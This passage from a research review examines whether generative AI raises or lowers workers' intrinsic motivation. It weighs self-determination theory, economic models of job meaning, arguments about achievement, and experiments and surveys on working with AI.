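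*Perceived Generative AI Complementarity in Relation to Job Engagement and Job Embeddedness* suggests how AI could have such effects. If AI does the repetitive information processing, employees can concentrate on interpretation and judgement. AI also gives them immediate feedback and alternatives to compare. When employees write prompts and evaluate the results, they make choices about how to work, which could support autonomy. But the paper notes that technology can widen or narrow employees' discretion, depending on how the work is designed.

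This last point partly explains the disagreement. An analyst who makes a forecast herself, asks AI software to look for mistakes and learns from the one it finds is getting informative feedback on her own work. A colleague who is given a finished forecast by the same software and has twenty minutes to approve it has hardly any work of her own to get feedback on, and is under pressure to agree. Self-determination theory predicts that AI will help the analyst and harm her colleague, but predicting the average effect on knowledge workers also requires data on how many work in each way. Frenzel-Piasentin, Finze and Kosok (2026), in *You Don't Have To Use What The AI Suggests*, found both kinds of effect in focus groups. AI supported autonomy and competence by raising productivity and helping people learn, but it could undermine both when people became dependent on it or felt that they were losing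 skills.

The optimistic prediction also depends on what people mean when they say they feel competent. Someone who runs an advanced analysis by asking for it in English may feel that she is skilled, or only that she has a good tool. If she credits the software with her success, feeling effective may add as little to her enjoyment as praise for work she doesn't regard as her own.

### A machine that nobody uses

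AI might reduce motivation even where nobody uses it. In *Replaceable but Employed*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) models workers who value not only pay but also producing something useful and the difference their own performance makes. If a machine can do the job, the worker's output is as useful as before but depends less on her, so the job means less to her even if her employer never buys the machine.

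The numbers in this example are invented. An analyst could get a job elsewhere that is worth 100 to her, so the pension fund has to offer her 100 in pay and meaning together. Writing the energy report gives her 30 in meaning, half from the report's usefulness and half from knowing that the fund would have no such report without her. The fund can therefore fill the job by paying 70.

A software company then demonstrates a system that writes equally good reports. The analyst loses the 15 that came from making a difference, so the fund must raise her pay to 85 to keep her. If the system costs 80, it was not worth buying while the analyst cost 70, but it is now cheaper than keeping her.

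| | Before the demonstration | Afterwards, if pay adjusts | Afterwards, if pay stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 70 | 85 | 70 |
| Meaning | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Total value of the job to the analyst | 100 | 100 | 85 |
| Is a machine costing 80 cheaper than the analyst? | No | Yes | No |

If pay stays fixed and the analyst can't easily move, she bears the whole loss. Her job is now worth 85 to her instead of 100, but she costs the fund only 70, so it has no reason to buy the machine. In this example, flexible pay would compensate her but make her worth replacing. A partial raise, to 78 for instance, would reduce her loss to 7 and still leave her cheaper than the machine.

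Gans also considers contracts that date from before the invention and pay workers more than is needed to keep them. Economists call the excess a rent. If the analyst's old contract paid 80 when 70 would have been enough, her rent would be 10. After the demonstration the job would be worth 95 to her, so the fund would have to pay her another 5 to keep her. The fund would bear that 5 of the loss, and she would bear the rest by losing her rent.

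The model also implies that an invention can be profitable but harmful. Suppose the system costs the developer 80 to run. The developer can charge the fund up to 85, because employing the analyst now costs that much. At a price of 84, the developer earns 4, while the fund pays 14 more than it used to for the same report. Together they are 10 worse off, and the analyst, who has taken the other job worth 100, is no better off.

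Gans points out that a developer may therefore profit from demonstrating a machine publicly before licensing it, because the demonstration lowers the value of the human alternative. In the model, better technical quality improves the output, but publicity alone only weakens human work.

Gans adds that developers may prefer to automate more meaningful, lower-paid tasks. In the illustration, the developer can charge up to 85 for replacing an analyst who used to earn 70. Suppose that another job pays 80 and loses only 2 in meaning when a machine becomes available. The developer could charge at most 82 for replacing that worker. If the two machines cost the same to build and run, the developer would profit more from automating the analyst's job, the more meaningful one.

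Evidence is needed to show how far a demonstration really lowers the meaning of a job, because this effect is an assumption of the model. Most professionals already know that somebody else could do their work, and many seem to find it meaningful anyway. Evidence from games is mixed. People still enjoy chess, although computers have long played it better than any human. But the Go champion Lee Sedol retired in 2019, three years after losing to the program AlphaGo, and explained that he could no longer be the best even if he became the top human player.

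Meaning in Gans's model is also closer to identified regulation than to intrinsic motivation. An unused machine makes the analyst's work less necessary, but she can go on enjoying the work. The machine's existence could still harm her sense of competence, but only if she compares her ability with the machine's.

Self-determination theory would also differ from the model on whether a pay rise can make up for lost meaning. In the model, an analyst who gets 15 more in pay and 15 less in meaning is as well off as before. Under the theory, the money doesn't satisfy any of her three needs, so she might agree that the new terms were fair and still dread going to work.

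### Coping with the loss

Even if AI takes over tasks that people enjoyed, they may find others just as satisfying. Hermann and colleagues list five ways workers could cope with threats from generative AI and protect their professional identity. Puntoni illustrated each one for Knowledge at Wharton.

- Direct resolution means dealing with the threat itself, for example by taking a course in using AI.
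- Symbolic self-completion means reminding oneself and others of one's worth. A consultant might draw attention to the human insight in a presentation.
- Dissociation means moving away from AI, as when a graphic designer goes back to old techniques. It can include sabotage, where employees act so as to make the AI fail.
- Escapism means disengaging from the work. The AI does it while the employee scrolls on a phone.
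- Fluid compensation means finding out what AI does badly and shifting one's skills in that direction.

Direct resolution and fluid compensation could make up for lost competence, because they lead people to develop new skills. But both depend on those skills keeping their value, and Puntoni doubts that they reliably will. Two years before the interview, courses in writing prompts were a popular topic, but developers were increasingly building that skill into the systems. He also finds it difficult to say which abilities AI won't acquire. An employee who retrains every year for tasks that AI then takes over may learn constantly without ever feeling that she has mastered anything.

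The other three strategies are less likely to restore enjoyment. Someone who keeps pointing out the human element in her work may be acting from introjected regulation, since she is defending her self-worth. Escapism resembles amotivation. Dissociation might work well for a designer who loves old techniques and has clients who will pay for them, but few employees can choose their methods so freely. Hermann and colleagues drew the list from general research on coping, so it is a reasonable guide to what workers might do, but not to how many will choose each strategy or whether those strategies will help.

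### Achievement gaps

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argued in 2021 that automation will often leave people with work that offers less chance of achievement. In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter (2024) explains that Danaher and Nyholm assess an achievement by the value of the result, the person's part in causing it, the effort or commitment it took, and whether the person pursued it voluntarily. They think automation can reduce the first three and so leave "achievement gaps" in jobs that still exist.

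Suppose software writes the energy report and the analyst checks it. The report is as valuable as ever, but her contribution might be two corrected figures and a rewritten heading. She did little to cause the result, and it took her an hour instead of a week. Danaher and Nyholm distinguish between people who supervise machines, people who maintain them and people who follow their instructions, and think the threat differs between these roles. A supervisor who plans the report and has the software carry out her plan would keep more of the achievement than a checker.

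Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther have extended the argument to effort. They say that when AI can produce a result without human help, people can no longer rationally aim to produce it. This would threaten motivation more directly than the loss of credit, since it takes away a reason to try. It would affect people who work for the result much more than those who enjoy the process.

Scripter replies that the achievement gap argument is ambiguous. It could mean that automation removes some chances for achievement, which is easy to accept, or that it removes more than it creates, which is more worrying. Scripter thinks Danaher and Nyholm haven't shown the second claim, because they overlook two ways automation can add to people's achievements.

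Scripter uses the term "achievement spread" for cases in which automating part of a job lets less skilled people achieve its main purpose. If AI diagnoses cancer accurately, a few elite specialists lose their advantage, but a doctor in rural West Virginia can save patients who would otherwise have died. One objection is that saving a life is no achievement if the machine makes it easy. Scripter imagines a healer who cures any illness with a touch of her finger, and agrees that her cures would not be achievements, because they take no effort. Doctors with AI differ from her because diagnosis is only one of their tasks and the rest remain hard.

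This defence becomes weaker as AI takes over more of those tasks. Scripter limits it to the near and medium term, and adds that achievement spread is typical only where people aren't competing. One doctor's success in curing patients, for example, takes nothing away from another's. But much knowledge work is competitive. A forecast stops giving the pension fund an edge over other investors once they all have the same software, and a scientist may get little credit for being the second to make a discovery.

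The other possibility is an achievement swap, in which automation frees time for different tasks that also allow achievement. An economist told Scripter that statistical work once involved many difficult calculations. Computers now do these, and economists spend the time designing statistical models instead. The new work is as demanding as the old but more enjoyable, so the change "feels like a win" to the economist. Bank tellers had a similar experience when cash machines freed them to advise customers.

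In the economists' case, software took over a tedious task and left an interesting one. The same is true for an analyst whose software cleans data so that she can think about prices. But if the software works out why prices moved and she is left to tidy the tables, she has lost the interesting task and kept the tedious one. Scripter accepts that only evidence can show which outcome is more common.

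Scripter also thinks that Danaher and Nyholm misdescribe one of their own examples, warehouse workers who follow a route planned by an algorithm. Scripter answers that choosing a path between the shelves was never much of an achievement, and that the work is still physically hard. But the workers have lost control over their movements, and the scanner that directs them also lets managers track their speed. Scripter calls this an autonomy gap. A manager who thought that the workers lacked achievement might organise contests and awards. According to self-determination theory, these could easily make things worse, since workers who already feel controlled might take them as more pressure.

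In this debate, whether someone has achieved something is partly a matter of fact, whereas the need for competence concerns what people experience. An analyst may be proud of a report that software mostly wrote, or feel nothing about an excellent one that she wrote alone. Achievement gaps therefore reduce motivation only if people notice them or if the remaining work feels less absorbing. Likewise, greater achievement may not increase motivation. A rural doctor who saves more patients with AI has achieved more on Scripter's account, but she may not feel more competent if she gives the software all the credit.

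### Taking part in a practice

Scripter accepts the idea that achievements help make work meaningful. Other critics reject it, and some of them say work gets its meaning from taking part in a practice. A practice is an activity, such as nursing, carpentry or philosophy, that has no finishing point and whose standards people develop as they go along. A nurse can finish treating a patient but can't finish nursing, and over the years she forms a better idea of what good nursing is. On this view, individual achievements matter because they belong to the practice.

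On this account, the analyst's practice is understanding energy markets, and the report is one product of it. If software writes the report but she still decides which questions are worth asking, she loses little of what made her work meaningful. But if her managers fix every question and method in advance, her work has little meaning, with or without AI. The practice view shifts attention from what the software can do to how much say employees have in their work, which is also central to autonomy.

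The practice view fits intrinsic motivation better than the achievement view does, because a person can enjoy a practice without producing anything. But the argument that practices are safe from automation is less convincing now. It rests on the premise that machines can take over only procedures whose steps somebody has defined, and current AI systems work out many of the steps themselves.

A practitioner could still reply that she takes part in the practice for its own sake, whatever machines can do. That reply works for a hobby, but employers usually pay for results and decide how much of the practice to leave to their employees. Automation can also limit learning, because people refine their standards by attempting tasks and finding out what goes wrong. An analyst who hands every forecast to an AI may keep the right to choose the questions but gradually lose the experience that would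 help her choose well.

### Satisfaction outside work

A more radical reply is that people can find elsewhere what they lose at work. Danaher himself made it in 2017, arguing that people can achieve excellence, contribute to society and find community through hobbies and volunteering. He also thought that most people would be better off with less work.

Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, answers that such losses may be impossible to make up, even if there are many other sources of meaning, because people's identities and projects have a history. Someone who has spent twenty years becoming a good forecaster can't replace that career with an equally worthwhile life in amateur dramatics, and she may have no access to the alternatives a philosopher would recommend.

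Scripter is writing about people who lose their jobs. The point applies less strongly to those who stay employed, since they keep their colleagues and much of their professional identity. But hobbies are also a weaker reply for them because, unlike people who are out of work, they have to spend the day on the job. Even if the analyst satisfies all her needs in the evening, her motivation at work could fall.

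### From unmet needs to lost enjoyment

The last premise is self-determination theory's central claim, and the best evidence for it comes from the surveys of employees. Gagné and colleagues also say that one mark of a basic need is that other needs can't substitute for it. If so, a gain in competence can't make up for a loss of relatedness. Proponents of AI would then have to show that it leaves every need at least as well satisfied as before, while critics would have to show harm to only one.

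Even if the premise is true, the loss could be small. An analyst may have ten tasks that support her sense of competence and barely notice the loss of one. Her new duties may also just bore her, which is less harmful than need frustration. But most of the threats Hermann and colleagues describe, such as compulsory tools and doubts about the worth of one's skills, are closer to need frustration.

Identified regulation could still keep the analyst writing good reports after she stopped enjoying it. But if Gans is right, AI weakens that motive too, and she might end up working mainly for her salary.

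## Experiments on working with generative AI

Self-determination theory predicts that people will enjoy work more if they do it themselves with AI's help than if they only approve what AI produces. Researchers can test such predictions by randomly assigning people to different ways of working with AI. Most experiments so far have been short, and most have measured something close to intrinsic motivation, such as satisfaction or felt autonomy, rather than intrinsic motivation itself.

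### Who has the ideas

In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) compared three designs for dividing a writing task between a person and ChatGPT. They asked 285 students to write a 1,000-word story without AI one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 on a second day. Each session lasted 105 minutes. Before the second story, the students learned how to write good prompts and were randomly assigned to one of the three designs.

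| Design | Ideas and outline | Drafting and editing |
|---|---|---|
| Human Confirmation | AI does them; the student approves or rejects | AI does them; the student approves or rejects |
| Human Creativity | The student does them without AI | AI does them; the student approves or rejects |
| Copilot | The student and AI work together | The student and AI work together |

The rules were strict. Students in the Human Confirmation group had instructions not to offer any ideas of their own at any stage.

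Students finished 36% faster on the second day, mostly because drafting took much less time, though practice may explain some of the gain. The three groups took about equally long, so students who kept the creative part of the task lost no detectable time.

The stories did differ in quality. Two fellow students and two outside raters scored each story from 1 to 7. Between the first and second day, the change in overall quality was 0.43 points worse under Human Confirmation than under Copilot. The gap between Human Confirmation and Human Creativity was smaller (0.27 points) and not statistically significant. Stories under Human Confirmation were also less interesting than those the same students had written unaided.

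Human Confirmation, in which students only approved the AI's work, was worst for good writers. Students who had written well on the first day did worse under it than under the other two designs. On the first day, students who scored higher on a test of verbal creativity also wrote better stories, but with AI this relationship disappeared. If the same happened in an office, talented writers would see less evidence of their talent in their results, the loss of feedback that critics of automation worry about.

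The results on satisfaction are less clear than the paper's summary suggests. On the second day, students in the Human Confirmation group were less satisfied with the writing process than the others and found it less flexible and less effective. They also rated the AI's help lower, although they credited it with more of the story. But the groups may have differed before they used AI, so it is safer to compare how much each group changed from the first day to the second. Flexibility ratings fell most clearly, from 5.10 to 4.31 out of 7 in the Human Confirmation group, but even there the difference between the groups' changes was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

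The students also wrote short essays about the experience, which help explain why Human Confirmation did worst. About 80% of the Human Confirmation group wrote that the AI had come up with the initial idea, while 78% of the Human Creativity group said they had come up with it themselves. The groups hardly differed in how they used AI for drafting. Students in the Human Confirmation group expressed less pride in their stories and less sense of partnership with the AI, though the difference in pride is narrowly non-significant after correcting for the number of themes Hosanagar and Ahn tested. Somewhat surprisingly, the groups did not clearly differ in explicit complaints about lost authorship.

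Hosanagar and Ahn think that people are more satisfied when they have made a real contribution, and compare this to the IKEA effect, people's tendency to value things more when they have helped to make them. One student in the Human Confirmation group felt "super removed from the content of the story". But this group's stories were also worse, so students may simply have been unhappy with a dull story. The experimenters' ban on ideas may also have felt controlling, whereas a student who had chosen to leave everything to the AI might not have minded.

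The reason for the students' dissatisfaction matters because ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date. If they were dissatisfied because their stories were poor, a better model might solve the problem. Hosanagar and Ahn attribute the dissatisfaction to a desire for agency, so they expect it to persist as AI improves. Their prediction is plausible, but they tested only one model.

### Narrower choices

A second experiment avoids the problem of poor results, because the people with the least freedom did best. Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024), in *Give Me a Choice*, asked 274 people to watch over a simulated delivery drone that flew by itself. At the end of each of ten 40-second videos, the drone ran into trouble, such as strong wind or a low battery, and the participant had to choose an action to save it. The screen always displayed six actions. One group could choose any of them. For the other groups,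 a simulated AI greyed out the actions it didn't recommend, leaving four, two or one. The right action always remained available, so participants with one option were bound to choose correctly.

Participants given only one option, chosen by the AI, made more accurate decisions but felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful than those with two or more options. Since their decisions were better, poor results can't explain why they found the task less meaningful. In theory people can feel autonomous without a choice, but these participants evidently found that hard, even though the AI's choice was always right.

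The effects also grew over the ten rounds. Most experiments on AI and motivation involve a single task, so if this pattern is typical, they could understate the effects on people who approve AI output every day. But the session took only about 40 minutes, and nobody knows whether the effect would keep growing for a month or level off after an hour. The drone task is also very different from writing an energy report, and it involved no generative AI.

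Among participants with a real choice, those who felt more autonomous also made better decisions. Autonomy may have improved their performance, but it's at least as likely that repeatedly saving the drone made them feel more in control.

*The New Social Image* (2026) reports an experiment that varied how competent an AI system was and how far it acted on its own initiative. About 50 participants rated the resulting work and their own autonomy. Their autonomy ratings averaged about 3.7 when the AI was low in competence, initiative or both, but only 2.4 when it was high in both.

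*The New Social Image* also reports lower "work motivation" with proactive AI, but the term is misleading. The score comes from the Job Diagnostic Survey, a questionnaire that combines ratings of features such as variety and autonomy into an estimate of how motivating a job ought to be. Participants who report less autonomy therefore get a lower score, even if they enjoy the work just as much.

### Help that nobody asked for

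Proactive AI might also make people doubt their own abilities. In *When AI-Based Agents Are Proactive*, Diebel, Goutier and colleagues (2024) asked 92 people to imagine writing code for a new software feature and taking longer than usual. In one version, the participant asks an AI agent called CoCreator to take over, while in the other, CoCreator interrupts and offers to do so. In both versions, the agent writes the code and passes it to the team without human review.

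Participants then rated statements about their confidence, including one that CoCreator made them feel less sure they had the skills to do their work. On a scale from 1 to 7, this loss of competence-based self-esteem averaged 4.21 after the unrequested offer and 3.45 after the requested help. Participants also expected to be less satisfied with the system when it had interrupted them (3.14) than when they had requested help (4.23).

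The difference in self-esteem is the less certain of the two. It falls just short of statistical significance on the reported averages alone, but becomes significant once Diebel and colleagues adjust for age, gender, programming frequency and other characteristics. The difference was larger among participants who said they knew more about AI, so familiarity with AI doesn't seem to protect people.

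The wording of the two stories may explain some of the effect. When CoCreator interrupts, it tells the participant, "I have noticed that you are taking more time than usual". That remark would annoy most programmers even if it came from a colleague. The agent also says that the participant won't be able to review the code, whereas in the other story the participant decides not to review it. The experiment therefore combined an unrequested offer with a mild criticism and a loss of control. A less intrusive offer that let the participant review the code might do much less damage.

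Larger studies do suggest that the basic effect is real. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) describes two experiments with imagined scenarios, one with 761 participants and one with 571. In both, participants found help more threatening to their self-image, and were less willing to accept it, when it came before they had asked. The first experiment also compared AI with human helpers, and participants found AI help more threatening. This result goes against the idea that people should mind help from software less because software can't look down on them.

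The threat also depends on how much the task matters to the person. In *Proactive and Reactive Help from Intelligent Agents in Identity-Relevant Tasks*, an experiment with 135 people, unrequested help threatened participants' self-image more when the task was relevant to their identity. An analyst might welcome software that offers to format her tables but resent an offer to help with her forecast, even if she needs the most help with the forecast.

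In self-determination theory, an unrequested offer of help can imply that the analyst is failing and can pressure her to hand over the work. When she asks for help, she decides for herself whether she needs it and what to hand over. But participants in all these studies only imagined the situation, and people may predict more hurt feelings than they would have during a busy workday. Diebel and colleagues also had no group without AI, so their experiment can't show that requested help lowers self-esteem.

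### Feeling competent and becoming competent

A feeling of competence may not last if people's skills stop growing. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) measured both the feeling and the skills in a trial for the AI company Anthropic. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

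The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers at work and think that errors explain much of the gap in quiz scores. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors, compared with only one for the median programmer with AI. Errors involving Trio forced people to work out how it behaves, which the quiz tested.

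How people used the AI also seems to have mattered. The four programmers who had it write all their code took 19.5 minutes and scored 39% on average. The seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65%, about as well as the group without AI. The comparison is only suggestive, because the groups are tiny and the programmers chose their own approach. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious to begin with.

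On average, both groups reported high enjoyment, even though the programmers with AI learned less during the hour. Those programmers found the tasks easier and recognized that they had learned less. About a quarter of participants left comments, in which people without AI described the task as fun, while some of those with AI said they had felt "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding.

Over a year, a programmer who keeps finishing tasks without understanding them may come to feel that she isn't progressing, or she may go on feeling effective until the software fails and she has to find the error herself. The trial was too short to show either outcome. Its participants also received a flat fee of $150, were told to finish as fast as they could, and had no job that depended on knowing Trio, so they had little reason to learn when they could delegate.

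The assistant ran on GPT-4o and only answered questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents, which need less human participation, to reduce learning further. This seems likely for people who delegate whole tasks, though an agent that finishes routine work quickly could leave time for asking questions.

Other research suggests that the result isn't unique to Trio. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises controlled experiments in which AI help repeatedly raised people's immediate performance, while their later ability without it stayed flat or fell. The size of the drop varied with how the AI was set up to help. The paper cautions that this doesn't prove AI is eroding learning on a large scale, because experiments cover few people and records of AI use at work don't show who is learning.

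Shen and Tamkin also describe a study by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without technical training could do data science with AI, but not after they lost access to it. Wiles and colleagues called the AI an "exoskeleton". A consultant who can now analyse data may well enjoy doing so, and self-determination theory doesn't require her skill to be independent of her tools. But her sense of competence depends on her employer continuing to pay for the software.

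### A human or an AI partner

Experiments that compare human with AI partners bear on relatedness, though most don't measure it directly.

People often say they would rather work with AI. In *From humans to AI*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2025) asked 150 people who had used generative AI to imagine writing a short story with either another person or an AI. Their willingness to collaborate averaged 6.12 out of 7 with the AI and 5.35 with the person. Participants expected the AI's contribution to be more novel and, contrary to the researchers' prediction, more useful. The researchers designed a second experiment, with 243 people, to repeat the test in a different setting. In a later experiment with 294 people, the results depended on participants' need to belong.

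These preferences don't show that AI satisfies the need for relatedness. Someone may choose an AI partner because it is quick and won't argue, and still miss having a colleague to talk to. The human partner in the imagined scenario was also an unnamed stranger, who is a poor substitute for a colleague of ten years.

The best-known field experiment in this area is *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025). It randomly assigned 791 Procter & Gamble employees to work on real product development problems either alone or with a colleague, and either with or without AI. In the published version, individuals with AI performed as well as pairs without it.

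They also felt better than people who worked alone without AI. Fortune (2025) reports that positive emotions (excitement, energy and enthusiasm) were 46% higher among individuals with AI and 64% higher among teams with AI, and that negative emotions such as anxiety and frustration were about 23% lower. Ratings of excitement have no natural zero, so percentages are an odd unit for them, and the figures may originally have been fractions of a standard deviation. Either way, the effect is substantial and suggests that working with AI does not have to be joyless.

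Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that AI can fill part of the social and motivational role of a teammate. But excitement is not evidence of relatedness. The most positive group had both AI and a human colleague, so the colleague may have contributed to their enthusiasm. An employer who relied on this result to replace pairs with individuals using AI might maintain performance but lose some of that enthusiasm. Some of the excitement may also have come from using a new tool on an interesting problem, and would fade as the tool became familiar.

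The Procter & Gamble experiment and the study of students' stories don't really contradict each other, because people used the AI differently. The employees solved problems with its help. The unhappiest students had to hand the thinking over to the AI, while the students who worked with it throughout were about as satisfied as those who had planned their stories alone.

### Measuring motivation itself

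Few researchers have asked people who work with AI about their intrinsic motivation, and their studies have weaker designs than the experiments above. In *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026) asked people to recall one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. In an American sample of 201 people, intrinsic motivation averaged 4.93 out of 7 for the work made alone and 4.08 for the work made with AI. In a British sample of 250, the averages were 4.81 and 4.21.

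In these studies, Carson and colleagues randomised only the order in which people recalled the two works, though they call the studies experiments. The participants had decided when to use AI, and may have saved it for projects they cared less about. In the British sample, 59 people chose a craft, hobby or DIY project as the work they made alone, and 25 chose one as the work they made with AI. Most of the works in both samples were unpaid, so the findings apply more to hobbies than to jobs.

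The questionnaire asked about people's reasons for making the work. Some reasons, such as wanting to learn, fit intrinsic motivation well, while wanting "to express my true self" is closer to integrated regulation. But participants also reported less positive emotion when they recalled working with AI, which suggests they enjoyed it less.

In the British sample, the gap in intrinsic motivation disappeared once Carson and colleagues adjusted for how much effort each piece of work had taken. They conclude that motivation may respond to effort in general and not to AI in particular. But people use AI largely to save effort, so the adjustment may exclude the main way AI lowers motivation. Participants felt less authentic about AI-assisted work even after the adjustment.

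Hu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Rather Than Replacing*, studied English writing among 120 Chinese first-year students for six weeks. They assigned whole classes, rather than individual students, to different conditions. One class had ordinary lessons, one had an AI chatbot write full drafts and changed little, and one used the chatbot for brainstorming and feedback but wrote its own texts. At the end, intrinsic motivation averaged 3.42 out of 5 in the ordinary class, 3.15 in the full-draft class and 4.25 in the class that used AI for support. The full-draft class also did worst on a new essay topic.

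The pattern fits self-determination theory, and the study lasted six weeks, longer than any of the others. But each condition had only one class, so other differences between the classes may explain the result. The class that did best was also explicitly taught how to question and revise AI suggestions, so students may have enjoyed the better teaching.

Adjusting for initial motivation and English raises the average of the class that adopted AI drafts from 3.15 to 3.71, which puts it above the ordinary class. This is also odd, because the classes hardly differed on either measure at the start, and adjusting for small differences shouldn't normally have such a large effect. The class that used AI for support keeps its advantage with or without the adjustment, but the study doesn't reliably show whether replacing students' writing lowers their motivation.

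All these measures are self-reports. Research on AI has almost never used the free-choice measure, which was central to the early research on rewards. Hosanagar and Ahn asked students whether they would use the same writing process again, but a student might say yes because the process was efficient, even if it bored her.

*Optimized but Unowned* (2026) comes closer to studying behaviour. People felt less ownership of goals that AI had written for them, particularly if they had little confidence in their own abilities. Those who felt more ownership were more likely to start acting on their goals, but this is a correlation, so it doesn't establish that having AI write the goals made people less likely to act. People may also start on a goal without enjoying it.

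Corgnet, Fumagalli and Rezaei (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in the workplace*, registered a trial in which they plan to have 900 people design a book cover with either another participant or ChatGPT. Participants will rate their competence, autonomy, relatedness and enjoyment, and then choose between a similar creative task and a repetitive one. Corgnet and colleagues will vary the length of the repetitive task to estimate how strongly people want to do the creative task again. They expect an AI partner to reduce relatedness, which would lower enjoyment, but to make the team work better, which would raise it.

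The registration dates from December 2025, runs to January 2029 and contains no results yet. The results will show whether people prefer designing a book cover with ChatGPT or with a stranger. Every participant has a partner, so the study won't show whether people would rather work alone, which is the comparison that matters to an analyst who used to write her report by herself.

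## Surveys of AI use and psychological needs at work

Most experiments with generative AI lasted a few hours at most, and few involved people's own jobs. Surveys let researchers ask employees about their everyday work. People who use AI more at work usually report slightly more need satisfaction, engagement or meaning, much as the optimists predicted. But most of these surveys compare people who partly chose how much to use AI, and studies with stronger designs have more mixed results.

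### How AI users rate their needs

*When Healthcare Professionals Use AI* reports a survey of 280 healthcare professionals in China who had used medical AI, such as software that suggests a preliminary diagnosis. In February 2024 they rated how much they relied on AI and how complex their jobs were, on a scale from 1 to 5. A month later they rated their need satisfaction and their well-being at work on the same scale.

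| Need | Link with AI use (β) | What one of the statements was about | Effect of a complex job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.27 | Still being able to follow one's own approach to diagnosis | No detectable link above a complexity of 3.8 |
| Competence | 0.33 | Feeling capable at work | No detectable link above a complexity of 4.2 |
| Relatedness | 0.36 | Feeling that the AI is as caring and supportive as a colleague | None found |

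A β of 0.27 means people whose AI use was one standard deviation higher scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on autonomy, after adjustment for age, gender, education and years in the job. The associations are modest but respectable for a survey.

The coefficients are less impressive given the wording of the survey statements. A doctor who agrees that she can "still" follow her own approach when she uses AI has kept her autonomy, but she may have had just as much before. The relatedness coefficient is the largest in the table but the least informative about the need it is named after, because the relatedness statements are all about closeness to the AI. A radiologist could give the software top marks and still feel that she matters to none of her colleagues.

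The paper attributes the results for complex jobs to AI's limited help with difficult cases. Average complexity was 3.4, so perhaps a third of the sample had jobs complex enough for the link with autonomy to disappear. These jobs are the most like those of senior analysts and scientists. But AI has improved considerably since early 2024, and better software might help with harder cases or take them over.

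Job complexity may also explain part of the link between AI use and need satisfaction. People with complex jobs used AI more and reported more satisfaction of all three needs, but the coefficients in the table aren't adjusted for complexity. A rough calculation from the paper's correlations suggests that adjusting for it would reduce the link between AI use and autonomy from 0.26 to about 0.15.

Watermann, Lermer and Kubowitsch (2026), in *From AI use to positive functioning*, surveyed 379 employees who used AI at work, mostly young and with little work experience. They registered their plan in advance and distinguished between using AI to process information, as in translation, and using it to solve problems. People who used AI more for problem-solving trusted it more, and those who trusted it more reported more autonomy, competence and "relatedness to technology" while using it. But none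 of these three needs was significantly linked to well-being or engagement at work.

This fits poorly with the theory's central claim, at least as applied to AI. Watermann and colleagues suggest that need satisfaction during AI use may have little to do with how people feel about their work in general. That seems plausible, since a programmer can feel in full control of her coding assistant and still be miserable under her manager. There may also be a statistical reason, because the three needs tend to rise and fall together, which makes their separate effects hard to detect.

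In the healthcare survey, by contrast, all three needs helped to explain the link between AI use and well-being. But the statements about well-being, like those about needs, mentioned AI. For example, participants rated whether their work had become more interesting since AI was introduced. Anyone who liked the software had reason to agree with both sets of statements, so the answers would correlate even if meeting the needs had no effect on well-being.

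### Meaning and engagement

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain their results by the needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness, but they did not measure those needs. They surveyed 360 full-time employees, mainly in information technology and finance, three times, two weeks apart. Participants first rated how often they used AI, then how meaningful and engaging their work was, and finally their well-being.

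People who rated their AI use one point higher, on a scale from 1 to 5, scored 0.21 points higher on meaningfulness of work, 0.32 points higher on engagement and about 0.12 points higher on well-being. One of the well-being statements was "My work is very interesting", so this scale is closer to intrinsic motivation than its name suggests. But the scale also overlaps with meaningfulness and engagement, so it is unsurprising that those two measures statistically accounted for the link between AI use and well-being.

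The links were stronger among people who scored higher on what Zhang and colleagues call the quality of human–AI collaboration. At low scores, AI use had no detectable link with well-being through either meaningfulness or engagement. They conclude that AI helps people who have a good partnership with it. But the sample statements are about whether AI takes part in the employee's decisions and problem-solving, so they measure how much AI does. An analyst who lets AI make most of her decisions would score high. Taken at face value, the results show that the people who gained most were those whose work involved AI most, which fits poorly with Hosanagar and Ahn's finding that students were least satisfied when AI did the thinking.

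Zhang and colleagues also made a strange adjustment by controlling for how many hours a day participants used AI. The coefficients therefore compare people who spend the same time with AI but describe their use as more or less frequent, and these people may differ mostly in enthusiasm.

Sun, Hu and Su (2026), in *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age*, found a similar pattern among 516 Chinese knowledge workers, recruited by asking participants to pass on the invitation. Those who collaborated more with AI were more engaged in their work, partly because they found it more meaningful and had more confidence in their own ideas. But the paper's description of collaboration includes results such as better performance and employee satisfaction. If the questionnaire follows that description, people who are unhappy with AI can't score very high on collaboration, so some of the link with engagement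 is true by definition.

### Why the positive links may mislead

People partly choose how much to use AI. An analyst who likes her job may have more energy for trying new software, and one whose manager trusts her may be free to use it only where it helps. AI use would then correlate with enjoyment and autonomy without increasing either. The healthcare survey and Watermann and colleagues' survey also included only people who used AI, so they missed anyone who had avoided AI or stopped using it.

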